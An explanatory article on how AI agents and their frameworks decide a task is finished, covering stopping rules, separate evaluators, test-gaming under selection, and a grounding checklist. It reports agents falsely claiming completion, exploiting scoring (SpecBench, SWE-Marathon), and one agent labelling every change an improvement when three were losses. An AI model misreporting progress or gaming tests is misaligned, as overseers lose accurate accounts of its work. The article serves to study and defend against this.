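- A reminder just before the reply reduced missing reports from 25.4% to 16.6% at the points where the agent could act. It did not stop the models from acting instead of reporting, which they did about half the time.
- Turning on reasoning changed accuracy before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 percentage points, far less than the gap between those reports and the final ones.
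- Asking directly for the stage worked well when the model had left out its report, with 98.1% correct answers. All of those cases had the same correct answer, however. When the model had already wrongly reported completion, it repeated the error in all 820 follow-ups.

An agent's report can also change when its task does not. When the researchers took away the tool for the next step and told the model that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that their own part was done, but a program that reads "completed" can't distinguish that from a finished task.

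### Who decides when the work is done

Many agent systems let the agent decide whether to continue or stop. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 software frameworks and found that 13 normally base this decision on a signal from the model. The signal may be a phrase, a special finishing command or a reply that contains no command. In OpenHands, a coding framework, a reply without a command marks the task as finished, even though the framework has a separate status for a stuck agent.

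The same study also compared stopping rules on scripted two-step tasks with eight models. When a missing stage tag ended the attempt, the models completed 40.8% of the tasks. When a reply without a command returned control to the user, they completed 53.8%. Under a third rule, a program checked the state of the environment and sent the agent a message to continue if work remained. The models completed 81.1% of the tasks when this message also told the agent to use default values for missing details, but again only 40.8% when it didn't. The agent needed an instruction it could act on as well as a correct check that the task was unfinished.

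Recent products let the user state a completion condition, as Claude Code does with its `/goal` command. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a separate small model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. This model runs no commands and opens no files, so Anthropic recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test suite. It also recommends stating anything that must not change, such as the other test files. The loop stops if the agent replies for several turns without using a tool. A user can also set up a script to make the decision instead of the model.

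OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves the decision to the working model. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the model must first compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results, logs and files. The guide recommends that users specify six things:

1. the outcome
2. the evidence that will prove it
3. what must not get worse
4. which files and tools the agent may use
5. how it should choose its next attempt
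6. when it should report that it is blocked

An agent that stops because it ran out of budget doesn't count as finished. An executive at a software company told VentureBeat that the two developers had released the same command within days of each other but disagreed about who decides when the work is done.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a different feature, which gives the evaluator more access. A grader checks the finished product against a list of criteria without seeing how the agent reasoned. The agent gets three rounds by default, and the user can allow up to 20. In a worked example in *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give the grader the same tools as the writer, so it can open every web page the writer cites.

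Nowicki and Bhat's writer had to report a charging company's losses from its official annual or quarterly report. The grader rejected the first draft because it cited a news article. The second draft cited a page on the regulator's website, but the grader opened the page, found a press release, and rejected that draft too. The third draft passed. A grader that checked only whether the draft covered the topic would probably have accepted the first one. Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the criteria require specific evidence.

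The agent toolkit Strands Agents offers both kinds of check. The user can describe the goal in words and have a judge decide whether the agent has met it, or supply a program that checks, for example by running the tests. The judge uses the agent's own model by default. The number of attempts is also unlimited by default, so a designer should set a limit if the goal may be impossible.

A separate evaluator reduces the risk that a model will approve its own work, but it doesn't always have new evidence. In Claude Code, the evaluator is a small model that reads the same conversation as the agent. Codex checks its own work but can run the tests again. For a goal such as more signups, both need access to the actual number of signups.

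### What selection does to a measure

Even a check based on good evidence can become misleading once a designer uses it to decide which behaviour to keep. An agent can pass by achieving the result or by affecting the measure in some other way, and the designer will tend to keep whichever behaviour passes more often. An early example is the agent that rode its bicycle in circles for reward.

Suppose a designer trains a coding agent in rounds, each time keeping the attempts that pass a set of visible tests. In the first round, 90% of attempts are honest and 10% are written only to satisfy those tests. Honest attempts pass 60% of the time and always work when they pass. The others pass 95% of the time and never work. In each later round, the two kinds appear in the same proportions as among the attempts that passed the round before.

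| Rounds of selection | Attempts aimed only at the tests | Attempts that pass | Attempts that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 53% | 78% | 28% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 5% |

The pass rate rises throughout, while the share of working programs falls sharply. This can happen even if no single attempt gets better at cheating.

If a hidden test caught half of the dishonest passes, only 47.5% of dishonest attempts would pass. Honest attempts would then pass more often, so selection would reduce cheating. But the same test would be too weak for a harder task where honest attempts pass only 30% of the time, because selection would still favour cheating.

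In *SpecBench* (2026), agents working on long programming tasks got nearly identical scores on visible tests, but their scores on hidden tests differed sharply. The average gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. It was smaller for more capable models but did not disappear.

Cheating can also take less effort. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), attempts to exploit the scoring used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. The researchers found at least one such attempt on 15 of the 20 tasks they audited, but none earned a reward, so careful design can keep this kind of cheating from being rewarded.

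Hiding the measure helps for a limited time. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for the change in its error on a fixed, hidden set of examples, and subtracting reward when the error rises. Goodhart's law, in the title, is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. But every answer from a finite test reveals something about the test, so repeated queries weaken its guarantees. A designer can slow this by reporting only whether a change passed, which lost little in Park and Choi's pilot.

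### One run, measured three ways

In one of the runs where Park and Choi's agent evaluated itself, it called every change an improvement, which shows why the point of comparison matters.

| Change | Signups | Difference from the previous version | Loss from the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | – | – |
| Remove two signup steps | 47 | +14 | 0 |
| Rewrite the page and add a clear button | 95 | +48 | 0 |
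| Remove a verification step | 104 | +9 | 0 |
| Add text about other users | 98 | −6 | 6 |
| Add an email field | 97 | −1 | 7 |
| Add a named testimonial | 91 | −6 | 13 |

The agent logged six gains, but the simulator recorded three gains and three losses. A check that accepted only higher counts would have rejected the last three changes and kept the version with 104 signups.

Such a strict check would also block detours, so suppose the designer tolerates a loss of up to 10 signups. As in the survey example, a test that compares each version with the previous one accepts all three harmful changes. A test that compares each version with the best so far rejects the last one, because the total loss has reached 13. The program can then go back to the version with 104 signups if it kept a copy.

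If the count varies by chance, the highest reading is partly luck. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten independent readings of an unchanged page will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Comparing new versions with that reading will lead to rejecting some real improvements. The designer should measure the old and new versions again under the same conditions before deciding.

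An outside measure can be accurate and still miss part of the goal, and no comparison can fix this. The third change in the table, removing the verification step, raised the number of signups, but some of the new accounts may be fake. In another run, the judge rejected a similar change for this reason, and the simulator counted the rejection as an error.

### A checklist for grounding

Park and Choi's experiment supports the outside check together with rollback. They recommend a permanent log too, but did not test it separately. A designer can combine these with the other precautions as follows:

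1. **Name the result.** Before the work starts, write down which fact outside the agent's record would show success, and which other facts must not get worse. For the web app, these could be confirmed signups and the share of fake accounts.
2. **Measure it independently.** Use a program that reads the database, the test results or the physical sensor directly. The agent should not be able to change the program or its data, and the designer should test this before each run.
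3. **Keep the full history.** Record every version, measurement, claim and verdict in a log that allows additions but no changes. Store the agent's claims separately from the measurements.
4. **Compare with the best version so far.** Measure both again if the results are noisy, and keep the tolerance for losses fixed.
5. **Make rollback possible.** Save each accepted version and restore the best one if a change fails. Check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.
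6. **Try detours on a copy.** Let the agent make several changes there, and judge the result at an agreed checkpoint. The live version then stays as good as it was.
7. **Hold something back.** Keep some tests for the final evaluation only, and replace any test that the agent has faced many times.
8. **Separate the reasons for stopping.** Record whether the agent succeeded, got stuck or ran out of budget, and accept "succeeded" only from the independent measurement.
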